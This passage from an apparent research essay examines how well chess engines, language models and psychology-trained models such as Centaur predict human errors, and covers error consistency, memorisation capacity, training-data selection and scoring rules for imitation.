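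Other models predict the moves of particular people. In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues continued Maia's training on the games of individual players, which improved accuracy by another four or five percentage points for players with many recorded games. Some of the error that looked random under a model of the average player came from individual habits. The method needed about 5,000 games per player. In 2025, a related group presented Maia4All, which first learns how players differ and can then adapt to a new player from 20 games.

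Nobody knows how close these models are to the noise ceiling. After the opening, most positions occur only once, so researchers can't see how often different people would choose the same move, or how often one person would choose it again. The steady gains show only that the earlier models had not reached the ceiling.

### What makes a blunder likely

It may be enough to predict the probability that the next move will be a blunder. Anderson, Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this probability in 2016, using endgames with so few pieces that computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. This standard is exact and doesn't depend on an engine's evaluation.

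They compared three possible predictors: the player's rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. Their main measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that would be blunders. In a sample where half the moves were blunders, they classified about 73 per cent of moves correctly using this measure alone. Rating alone or time alone did only slightly better than guessing, and a model with all the information reached about 75 per cent.

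A simple calculation shows why the position can matter so much. Suppose a player is 15 times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. If b is the share of legal moves that are blunders, then

P(blunder) = b / (b + 15(1 − b))

A player who is 15 times as likely to choose a given safe move as a given blunder will blunder 0.7 per cent of the time when a tenth of the available moves are blunders, 6 per cent when half are, and 38 per cent when nine-tenths are. A stronger player, for whom the ratio is 30, will still blunder 23 per cent of the time in the last case. Doubling the ratio therefore reduces the blunder rate less than moving from a position where nine-tenths of the moves are blunders to one where half are.

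Skill may still be important in chess despite this finding, because strong players may be better at avoiding difficult positions, and endgames with a handful of pieces are a small part of the game. The finding does suggest that people with limited resources should gather information about the situation before the person, at least when predicting only whether an error will occur. The researchers also found positions in which better players blundered more often than weaker ones. A model like Maia can reproduce this pattern if its training data contain enough similar positions, but a formula with one consistency parameter for each player cannot, because greater consistency always makes the better moves more likely.

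### Adding search to a learned model

Shallow search failed as a model of human play, but it can still improve one. Maia sometimes gives a high probability to a move that loses at once, because the position resembles others in which the move was good. A person would often notice the problem by looking a move or two ahead. In 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues combined the two methods by choosing move a with probability

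π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability from a network trained on human moves, Q(a) is the value that a search gives to the move, and λ controls how much the search counts. A very large λ gives the network's prediction, while a λ close to zero gives the move with the highest Q(a). If τ(a) is the same for all moves, the formula becomes softmax.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the search finds that the first is 1 unit worse than the others. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 27, 44 and 29 per cent. The first move remains quite likely because people do play it, but the second is now the most likely. In both chess and Go, the combination with a suitable λ predicted human moves better than the imitating network alone and also played better.

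Search helps here because it corrects errors that the network makes and people don't. In BEAST-GB, BEAST similarly supplies sensible predictions for gambles that the trees couldn't predict reliably on their own. A mixture needs two sources of predictions that make errors on different cases, and enough data to learn when to rely on each. The theory brings almost no benefit if the network has already learned the same things from the data, as with pretraining on 10,000 gambles.

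Learning from records alone works best when many people make the same errors and the predictor will face similar questions again. Maia could learn the blunders of players rated 1100 because millions of games contained them. Learning alone works poorly for the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, because most of her classmates have different bugs or none, and one test gives a general-purpose network too few answers to find her rule. A list of known bugs works better for her. But this advantage can shrink, because a network that has already learned how thousands of people differ needs little data from the next person, as Maia4All showed with 20 games.

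## How well language models reproduce human errors

Language models that are very good at a task can be poor at predicting how people get it wrong. They might seem able to predict these errors without a list of known human errors or a special record of choices, because developers train them to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of mistakes.

### Why a capable model can miss an error

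A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 45 to 52 − 17. To predict this, a language model has to give 45 a high probability. But nearly all the problems like this in its training text are followed by the right answer, and the better the model is at arithmetic, the more probability it gives to 35. That is also the sensible prediction unless something in the text it is given points to the pupil's error.

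Later training strengthens this tendency. Developers usually train a text-predicting model further on answers that people have rated or that a program can check. This rewards 35 and penalises 45. It also makes a model's answers less varied, according to research cited in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026). Oh and Gobet trained only models that had not been through this stage, and they cite a 2026 finding by Marcel Binz and colleagues that such training reduces the fit to human behaviour across model families and sizes.

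The causes of many errors also leave little trace in text. People correct most of their slips before anyone else reads them, and a page doesn't record how tired the writer was or which digit she forgot to carry. Some of these causes are limits that language models don't share. Most people can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, but a language model can look back at every digit in its input, so it would have to learn about the human limit from that limit's effects.

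### Early findings

Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai described one form of the problem in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). They had models play many participants in four well-known studies, including one in which participants estimate obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Most of the participants simulated by newer models, including GPT-4 in a later version of the paper, answered exactly 660 degrees centigrade, which is correct. The researchers called this a *hyper-accuracy distortion*. They suspected that it came from later training to make models more truthful, because earlier GPT models didn't seem to have it.

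Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported a similar change in 2023, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. As models grew, they more often gave the tempting answer that people give, but ChatGPT mostly answered correctly.

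In those studies the models answered the questions themselves or played a participant. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues instead asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what people would choose, using gambles from the choices13k dataset. The predictions were closer to expected value than people's real choices were, so the models treated people as more rational than they are. When the models had to infer what someone wanted from their choices, their inferences correlated highly with people's inferences. People also tend to expect others to be rational. The models may therefore have learned how people explain behaviour, which text describes at length, better than the behaviour itself.

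### Rational and human-like answers

Models do not always give the rational answer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025, revised early 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked twelve models sixteen questions from the psychology of judgment, 100 times each. They called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory and Bayes' rule, human-like if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are, and "other" if it was neither.

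One question comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In one version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between $500 more for sure and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classify this pattern as human-like and taking the sure option both times as rational. They classify gambling both times as "other", though a person who likes risk could consistently choose to gamble.

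The results for the four main models depended on the type of question. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
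| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models gave fewer human-like answers to preference questions and fewer rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 was mostly human-like on only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two belief questions. The same split appeared in a forecasting task, where people tend to expect recent highs and lows in a series of numbers to last longer than they do. The smaller models also made this error, but the larger ones estimated the persistence almost correctly.

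The belief results look like hyper-accuracy, since those questions have answers that a capable model can calculate. The preference results are harder to interpret. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes models adopt human preferences, but all their models had this training, so they couldn't compare models with and without it. The questions are also famous, so a model may have learned the usual human answer from textbooks.

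A model that always gives the typical human answer can still mispredict many individuals. In the original study, 84 per cent took the sure amount in the first version and 69 per cent gambled in the second, so between 53 and 69 per cent of people would make both choices. A model that gave this pair of answers every time would be wrong about at least 31 per cent of people.

### Fit to people across many experiments

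The models that Bini and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. In some of these, participants rate how much blame each of several people deserves for a bad outcome. The researchers ran every model ten times on each question and correlated its average answers with people's.

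The best model reached an R² of 0.59 on experiments in text, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. The average answers of a second group of people would reach 0.92 to 0.95. Larger models matched human answers better, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants to check that their versions were sound. The new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

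Wu and colleagues argue that hyper-accuracy does not explain the gap. Most of their questions have no right answer. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 73 per cent, and the model fitted people better where its accuracy compared well with theirs. Their argument is fair for these experiments, but they deliberately chose tasks that people do almost as well as possible, where a model can resemble people just by being right. We can't tell from this result what happens on tasks where most people make the same mistake.

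Wu and colleagues' main measure, R², could also miss hyper-accuracy. If people make errors on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of trials in three conditions and a model makes errors on 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the R² is 1. The model gets the order of difficulty right but makes far too few errors. Comparing the full distributions of answers would detect this, and Wu and colleagues also report such a comparison. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.10 on text, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human sample.

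### Training a model on human choices

Developers can also train a model to predict people's choices instead of answering correctly. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. They left the original model unchanged and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size. They calculated the loss only on participants' choices.

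For each experiment, Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They then tested on experiments that differed from the training data in story, structure or whole subject. The table gives the average log loss in nats.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
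|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions like those for law-school entry | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had a cognitive model to compare. When people chose among three slot machines, the cognitive model was hardly better than giving each machine an equal probability, which would produce a loss of 1.10.

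The comparison gives Centaur one advantage over the cognitive models. Researchers normally fit a cognitive model to each person's early choices and then predict that person's later ones. Here, the cognitive models had to predict new participants' choices with parameters fitted to other people, while Centaur could adapt to each new participant using their earlier choices.

### The dispute over shortcuts

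Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how Centaur predicts human choices by changing the text it received in four tasks. Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models in all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. When they gave it only a list of past choices, it did better than the cognitive models in two tasks. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data and does not truly understand instructions.

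But Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, not to follow instructions itself. The transcript in the misleading condition showed a person who had been told to press J but kept pressing other keys as well. The instruction should therefore affect only a good predictor's first few predictions, before the transcript shows that the person is ignoring it. Centaur also did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

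A model can often predict a person's next choice from their habit of repeating or alternating choices. If past choices alone predict behavior in a task better than a cognitive model does, Centaur's advantage in that task is weak evidence that it has learned how people use the rewards or other information they see.

In the tests by Oh and Gobet described earlier, smaller models trained on the same data as Centaur did badly when given only past choices, which suggests that they usually need more than that. The researchers also shuffled the order of trials in two experiments. This made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where earlier responses determined what came next. A model that only continued a sequence of key presses would be unlikely to behave this way. These results are evidence against the simplest shortcuts, but they come from the smaller models rather than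 Centaur itself and cannot rule out subtler shortcuts.

### Predicting a choice and producing a run of choices

All the losses above come from predicting one choice at a time, with the model given everything the participant has done so far. To replace participants, a simulation must produce the whole run, with its own earlier choices as the history. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why predicting single choices well doesn't guarantee simulating a whole run well.

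Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these rates swap halfway through. The person stays with the previous machine on 90 per cent of trials and switches mostly after losses. A model that always assigns a 90 per cent probability to the previous machine being chosen again will have a log loss of 0.47 bits, less than half that of an even guess. But when the model is used to generate choices, it switches on about one trial in ten regardless of the payouts, so after the swap it is as likely to leave the better machine as it is to leave the worse one.

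When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task, it predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less to the swap. In some runs it never changed machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. They compared Centaur with a simple learning model rather than with people, so this is evidence that Centaur is bad at reversing its choices but only indirect evidence that it differs from humans.

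The comparison with people in the Horizon Task is more direct, but the evidence conflicts. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur freely on this task and found that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues later found that it did not respond to the number of choices remaining as people do. Binz and colleagues estimated a bonus for the less familiar machine, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often Centaur picked the machine with the higher average payout. A model could match people on the first measure but not the second.

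*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested both abilities in eight models, including Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur. Most of the others were "System One" models, which choose from a fixed list in a single step without writing out their reasoning. Three of the 24 tasks had both a prediction test and a free-running test. The table compares four of the models on two of these three tasks, with losses in nats.

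| Model | Card sorting: correct when acting | Card sorting: loss when predicting people | Horizon: best choice when acting | Horizon: loss when predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nox | 32.1% | 1.552 | 86.0% | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 1.431 | 66.4% | 0.503 |
| Minitaur | 28.2% | 1.344 | 71.7% | 0.409 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 25.2% | 1.968 | 63.3% | 0.661 |
| Even guessing | 25.0% | 1.386 | 50.0% | 0.693 |
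| Model fitted to people | 48.9% | 0.840 | 74.6% | 0.400 |

In the card-sorting task, people have to work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Of the seven models whose weights are public, Nox performed the task best, but it predicted people's choices worse than giving every option an equal probability would, so its predictions must have been too confident. Minitaur predicted people best. In the Horizon Task, Nox was best at both performing the task and predicting people.

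These rankings depend partly on how a researcher turns a model's probabilities into choices. When Hou had every model take its most probable option, Minitaur was also the best of the seven at card sorting. That rule is a poor way to simulate people because it removes random error. Taking the most probable option raised Minitaur's rate of best choices in the Horizon Task from 72 to 84 per cent.

Average scores also hid differences in how the models erred. When playing freely, Minitaur kept using an old card-sorting rule on 22 per cent of trials and abandoned a correct rule on 15 per cent, compared with 7 and 2 per cent for people. In the Horizon Task, people chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices than when they had one. Given the same histories, the models predicted a change of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. The human data came from only six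 participants, but the difference was reliable for all eight models. Minitaur missed most of the effect that the experiment was designed to measure, even though its loss was close to that of the model fitted to people.

Free-running choices can still be useful to researchers who know these limits. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments and reported that such theories can generalise to people. If so, Centaur's choices share some systematic patterns with human choices.

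### Do simulated people vary enough?

A simulated population can have the right average but vary less than real people do. Wu and colleagues found that a model's answers varied very little when they asked it the same question repeatedly, so they had to estimate the distribution by asking the models what share of people would give each answer.

Running one model repeatedly produces something like occasion noise, the variation you would get from asking one person the same question many times. Most of the variation in a human sample may instead come from stable differences between people, which are level and pattern noise. Raising the randomness of a model's output doesn't reproduce these differences, because someone who answers one question unusually should also answer related questions unusually.

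One remedy is to give the model information about real individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans and compared simulations of them with their own survey answers and choices in economic games. Participants answered everything again two weeks later. In the first version of the study, simulations based on long interviews matched people's answers to a general survey about 69 per cent of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. The simulations therefore matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own.

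That score may overstate how much of the predictable part of people's answers the simulation captures, because the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers. On questions with two options, if people repeat 81 per cent of their answers, the ceiling could be nearly 90 per cent, which would make the score about 77 per cent.

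Ye and colleagues trained a model called Chiron to predict individuals and to match the spread of answers in a population. If the simulated answers vary too little, they distort the measured effect of an experiment. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages are 4.0 and 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.25, d is 0.4. A simulation with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a d of 2.

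Individual answers from experiments are rarely public, so Ye and colleagues created virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects. They trained a language model, Chiron, on the virtual respondents for 63 experiments and tested it on 15 others. Its estimates of the effect size d were off by 0.22 on average, while those of leading general models were off by 1.25 to 3.90. Chiron also predicted 50 per cent of individuals' answers correctly across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39 to 42 per cent for the general models.

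This is good evidence that training can restore much of the missing variation. It is weaker evidence about errors, because most of Chiron's data are questionnaires on personality and attitudes, which have no right answers. Also, very different sets of answers can have the same average and standard deviation. On a seven-point scale, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1 whether half the people answer 3 and half answer 5, or three-quarters answer 4 and an eighth each answer 2 and 6.

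### Erring on the same questions

A model can make as many errors as people do, and vary as much, but err on different questions. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called *error consistency* to detect this. Suppose a person is right on a share p of questions and a model on a share q. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

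e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the share on which they actually agree is o, error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

It is 1 if they err on exactly the same questions and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

The person described earlier favours the right answer on 80 questions out of 100 and gives her favoured answer 88.7 per cent of the time, so she is right about 73 per cent of the time. Different models would compare with her as follows.

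| Compared with her answers | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that is always right | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| A model that errs as often, but on unrelated questions | 61% | 61% | 0 |
| Her own answers on another day | 80% | 61% | 0.49 |
| A model that always gives her favoured answer | 89% | 64% | 0.69 |

Error consistency measures how much a model and a person agree beyond what chance would predict from their accuracy. A model that makes no errors scores zero, however often it agrees with the person. The person's own second set of answers scores only 0.49, so even a good model should not be expected to score close to 1. When Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition, neural networks agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict, although they agreed strongly with one another.

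Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. If a pupil answers 45 to 52 − 17 and a model answers 25, they count as agreeing, although the model has not predicted the pupil's answer. A stricter test counts how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the person, and it is most informative on problems where many wrong answers are possible.

A model that simulates a pupil should reproduce her errors without getting other problems wrong. If she always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, the model should answer 45 to 52 − 17 but 34 to 57 − 23, where her bug makes no difference. In 2024, Shashank Sonkar and colleagues trained language models on algebra solutions that contained particular misconceptions. The models learned the errors easily, but they also got worse at problems that the misconceptions should not have affected. Mixing in correct solutions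 fixed this, in some cases with only one correct example for every four faulty ones. A program had generated the solutions, so the result shows that a model can learn a bug that someone has already specified, which is easier than finding a real child's bug from a few answers.

### Does the model go through human steps?

Christiano asked whether a model reaches its forecasts through human reasoning. Predicting the next choice is the weakest evidence on this, since a rule that repeats the last choice can do it fairly well. Producing a realistic sequence of choices is better evidence, because a model that lacks part of the process, such as learning from losses, will usually diverge from human behaviour. But different processes can produce similar sequences. In a task where people vary in how much they plan ahead, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's sequences had much the same mix of planning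 and habit as people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces this pattern of human shortcomings, but argues that the model has no explicit mechanism for planning.

The most informative of the three tests is whether a predictor gives the same wrong answers as a person on new problems. Passing it rules out a memorised table of answers and most simple habits. But like the other two tests, it can't establish how the predictor produces those answers, because a predictor can work out the right answers and then change them to the person's wrong ones.

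Researchers can learn more by changing something that should affect the human process. For example, people's short-term memory is limited, so a model that copies the steps people take should fail where they do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that Centaur recalled far more digits than people do. Centaur does not seem to have the limit that causes people's errors in such tasks.

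Hou used a task in which people learn by trial and error which key goes with each picture. People's accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points when the number of pictures rose from two to six. A simulated observer that had the same history but never forgot showed no such drop, so the human errors came from memory. The model Nox was 86 per cent accurate, and its accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. Minitaur and Intern-Decision both showed drops close to the human one, although Minitaur was right 49 per cent of the time and Intern-Decision 78 per cent. Since very different behaviour can produce a similar drop, researchers would also need to compare the individual errors.

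A predictor can also help researchers find the process behind human choices, even if it doesn't use that process itself. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products based on ratings from four experts. Under a rule generated by another language model, people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people sided with a reliable expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. The formula's steps are also explicit, so anyone can test whether people follow them.

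## What it costs to model random error in detail

A simulated population can vary as much as a real one without matching it on who errs and when. A predictor can describe random error at three levels of detail: how often errors occur, what forms they take, and which error occurs at which moment. Learning how often errors occur takes little data. Predicting individual errors takes a great deal of information about the person, and the gain is often too small to justify it.

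### A typist's slips

Suppose a typist slips on 2 per cent of the words she types, and nothing on the page shows when. A predictor that gives every word a 2 per cent chance of containing a slip has an expected log loss of

0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) = 0.141 bits per word

on whether a slip occurs. A predictor that assumes a rate of 0.1 per cent has a loss of 0.201 bits. Learning the true rate therefore saves 0.06 bits per word, and the rate is a single parameter.

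The predictor also has to assign probabilities to what she types when she slips. A five-letter word with no double letters has 285 misspellings with one wrong, missing or extra letter, or with two neighbouring letters swapped. If the predictor treats them all as equally likely, each slip adds 8.2 bits to its loss. Suppose she hits a key next to the right one in 40 per cent of her slips, leaves out a letter in 30 per cent, swaps two letters in 20 per cent and does something else in 10 per cent. If each key has four neighbours, a slip adds only 5.5 bits on average to the loss of a predictor that knows these shares. The table gives the losses in bits per word.

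| What the predictor knows | Whether she slips | Which slip she makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor the forms | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| The rate | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| The rate and the share of each form | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Every slip in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the last 0.25 bits would require knowing the typist's hidden state at each moment, such as where her fingers are and what has distracted her. Rough information about her state hardly helps. Suppose she types half her words when tired, with a slip rate of 3 per cent, and half when rested, with a rate of 1 per cent. Knowing which state she is in saves only 0.004 bits per word, about a fifteenth of the saving from learning her average rate. A sensor on her fingers might do better. If it flagged one word in fifty, and half of the flagged words contained slips, it would catch half of all her slips but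 save only 0.04 bits per word.

A predictor should add detail as long as the expected gain over all its uses exceeds the cost of data, memory and computation. For N predictions, the rule is

N × (vΔ − r) > D + M

Here Δ is the number of bits the detail saves per prediction, v is the value of a bit, and r is the cost of the extra computation per prediction. D is the cost of collecting the data and learning from it, and M is the cost of storing the result.

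Over a million words, knowing the typist's error rate saves about 59,000 bits, knowing the shares of the different forms of error saves 54,000, and knowing how tired she is saves 4,000. A thousand words are enough to learn the rate well, since an estimate from that many adds only about 0.0007 bits per word to the loss on average. To account for her tiredness, the predictor needs a record of her sleep or working hours. If consulting this record takes more effort per word than a saving of 0.004 bits is worth, there is no gain in modeling her tiredness, however many words she types.

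Estimating a separate probability for each of the 285 misspellings would take thousands of slips, and she would have to type hundreds of thousands of words to make that many. The predictor can reduce the amount of her typing it needs by learning the common misspellings from many typists, since they all use similar keyboards.

### The floor in scaling laws

We know the typist's entropy only because we chose her slip rate. For real text, researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes, such as

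L(N) = E + A(N/10⁹)^(−η)

where N is now the number of parameters, and A and η describe how fast the loss falls as models grow. E is the floor, or irreducible loss.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* fits such curves to models' losses on web text from August 2026. It estimates the floor at 0.46 bits per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. (The value of 0.593 in the first section was for a shorter context and different text.) The largest model in one of the paper's families has 9.7 billion parameters and a loss of 0.64. Between 25 and 42 per cent of that loss is reducible, depending on the floor, so even with careful measurements we don't know precisely how much is left to learn.

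Halving the reducible loss takes between 9 and 38 times as many parameters, because the exponent η ranges from 0.19 to 0.31 across the families of public models. In some families the larger models also had more training data, so halving the loss took more data as well as more parameters. Even a developer with the resources to continue may find, well before the loss reaches the floor, that the remaining gain is worth less than the extra computation.

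### The memory needed for individual slips

A model could lower its loss on its training text by memorising each random error. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store this way. They trained models on strings of tokens drawn at random, so that no string helped to predict another. The entropy of such a dataset follows from its size, and a model's total loss can fall below that entropy only if the model memorises particular strings. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

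The slips in a million words of the typist's work contain about 250,000 bits of entropy. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need roughly 70,000 parameters to memorise them, and this would not help it predict the slips in her next million words. An estimate of her slip rate takes about 10 bits, or three parameters, and remains useful until her habits change.

Large models can store very little about each word of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it also stores 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments on real text, models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. With more data, they stored less about individual passages and learned patterns that applied to many. This fits Kulveit's claim that a bounded mind would devote little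 capacity to particular random errors, although the experiments concerned text in general rather than human mistakes.

Other estimates of capacity differ from 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts published estimates at 2 to 4, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 for another family of models, using a similar method. Capacity also depends on how often a model sees each fact during training. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. A particular slip may appear in the training text only once, so storing it probably takes more parameters than these figures suggest.

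Memorising slips also leaves a model less memory for more useful information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, even after 100 passes through the data.

### Choosing examples a model can learn from

Training on an unpredictable slip takes as much computation as training on any other example of the same length. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, proposed a way to avoid wasting that computation. They first train a small model on data set aside for the purpose. The main model then receives a large batch of examples but trains only on those with the highest

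reducible loss = loss of the main model − loss of the small model

If both models predict an example badly, it is probably noise, and the difference is small. The difference is also small if the main model already predicts the example well. An example gets a high score only if the small model has learned to predict it and the main model has not.

If the small model has learned that one writer usually types "definately" and the main model has not, the main model trains on her misspellings. For the typist, suppose the main model starts with a slip rate of 0.1 per cent and the small model has learned the true rate of 2 per cent. Each slip then has a reducible loss of 4.3 bits. This loss disappears once the main model has also learned the rate, and the main model stops using computation on individual slips. In this example, the method stops at about the level of detail that the cost rule recommends.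 But because the method chooses examples partly by their outcomes, the chosen examples may not contain slips at the true rate, so developers should check the main model's rate on unfiltered text.

On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million images with unreliable labels from the web, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training in an eighteenth of the steps, and its final accuracy was 2 per cent higher. The small model can be poor at the task itself, since the one used here was only 62 per cent accurate. In controlled experiments, older methods that choose the examples with the highest loss mostly selected examples with corrupted labels.

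Selecting training examples reduces computation by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of steps, because the main model has to score every example it might train on. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the large batch is ten times the size of the part selected, each step takes about 4.3 times as much computation as an ordinary one, so an eighteenfold saving in steps becomes roughly a fourfold saving in computation. Developers can save time by spreading the scoring over extra machines, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

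A later test on language models was less favourable. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), ordinary training reached a loss of 2.10 after 24 hours, while this method reached 2.16. In a comparison that excluded selection time, the method was slightly ahead, with 2.19 against 2.21. It chose better examples, but the improvement was too small to make up for the time spent finding them. The advantage on Clothing-1M may have been larger because so many of its labels were wrong.

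Newer methods estimate what a model can learn in other ways. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) describes a score for choosing tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards:

score = (1 − early reward) × max(0, improvement)

A task with an early reward of 0.5 that rises by 0.2 during training scores 0.1. A task where success is a coin flip stays at 0.5 and scores zero, despite having plenty of room for improvement. The disadvantage is that a hard task the model could learn later would also score zero. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) shares evidence between similar problems and suggests that a problem may be especially valuable if learning it makes harder ones nearby learnable. *Learning What Matters* (2025) reports that a model selected examples of counting early in training but did not get better at it, probably because it was not ready to learn the skill. A predictor's lack of progress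 on a human error so far is therefore not enough reason to give up on that error. The error may be random, or the predictor may need to learn something else first.

### Scoring only the features that matter

Designers can also decide in advance which parts of human behaviour to ignore. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor (jessicat, 2016) pointed out that it would be inefficient for a system to imitate people in every respect when we care about some respects more than others. She suggested scoring rules that emphasise the ones we care about most.

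In her simplest example, a person answers a question with a number. The predictor outputs only a mean and a variance, and training rewards it for giving the person's actual answers high probability under the corresponding normal distribution. To imitate the person, the system draws a number from that distribution. This matches the average and spread of the person's answers, but nothing else about how they answer. The same approach works for other features. One version uses a sequence of actions to estimate what a person wants, treats the person as a noisy learner with those aims, and matches how often they move between different kinds of situation.

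Taylor also proposed combining scores. A scoring rule is *proper* if no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities, as with log loss. The sum of two proper rules is also proper. A designer can therefore combine ordinary log loss with a score for matching the mean and variance, and give more weight to whichever is more important.

Leaving out the detail can make predictions worse. Suppose a doctor prescribes either 2 or 8 milligrams of a drug, equally often, for reasons that are not in the predictor's data. The mean dose is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. A predictor that gives each of the two doses a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per prescription. One that uses a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, rounded to whole milligrams, has a loss of 3.6 bits. The problem is more serious if the system imitates the doctor by drawing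 doses from the normal distribution. It will then prescribe more than 11 milligrams to about one patient in 44, although the doctor never prescribes more than 8.

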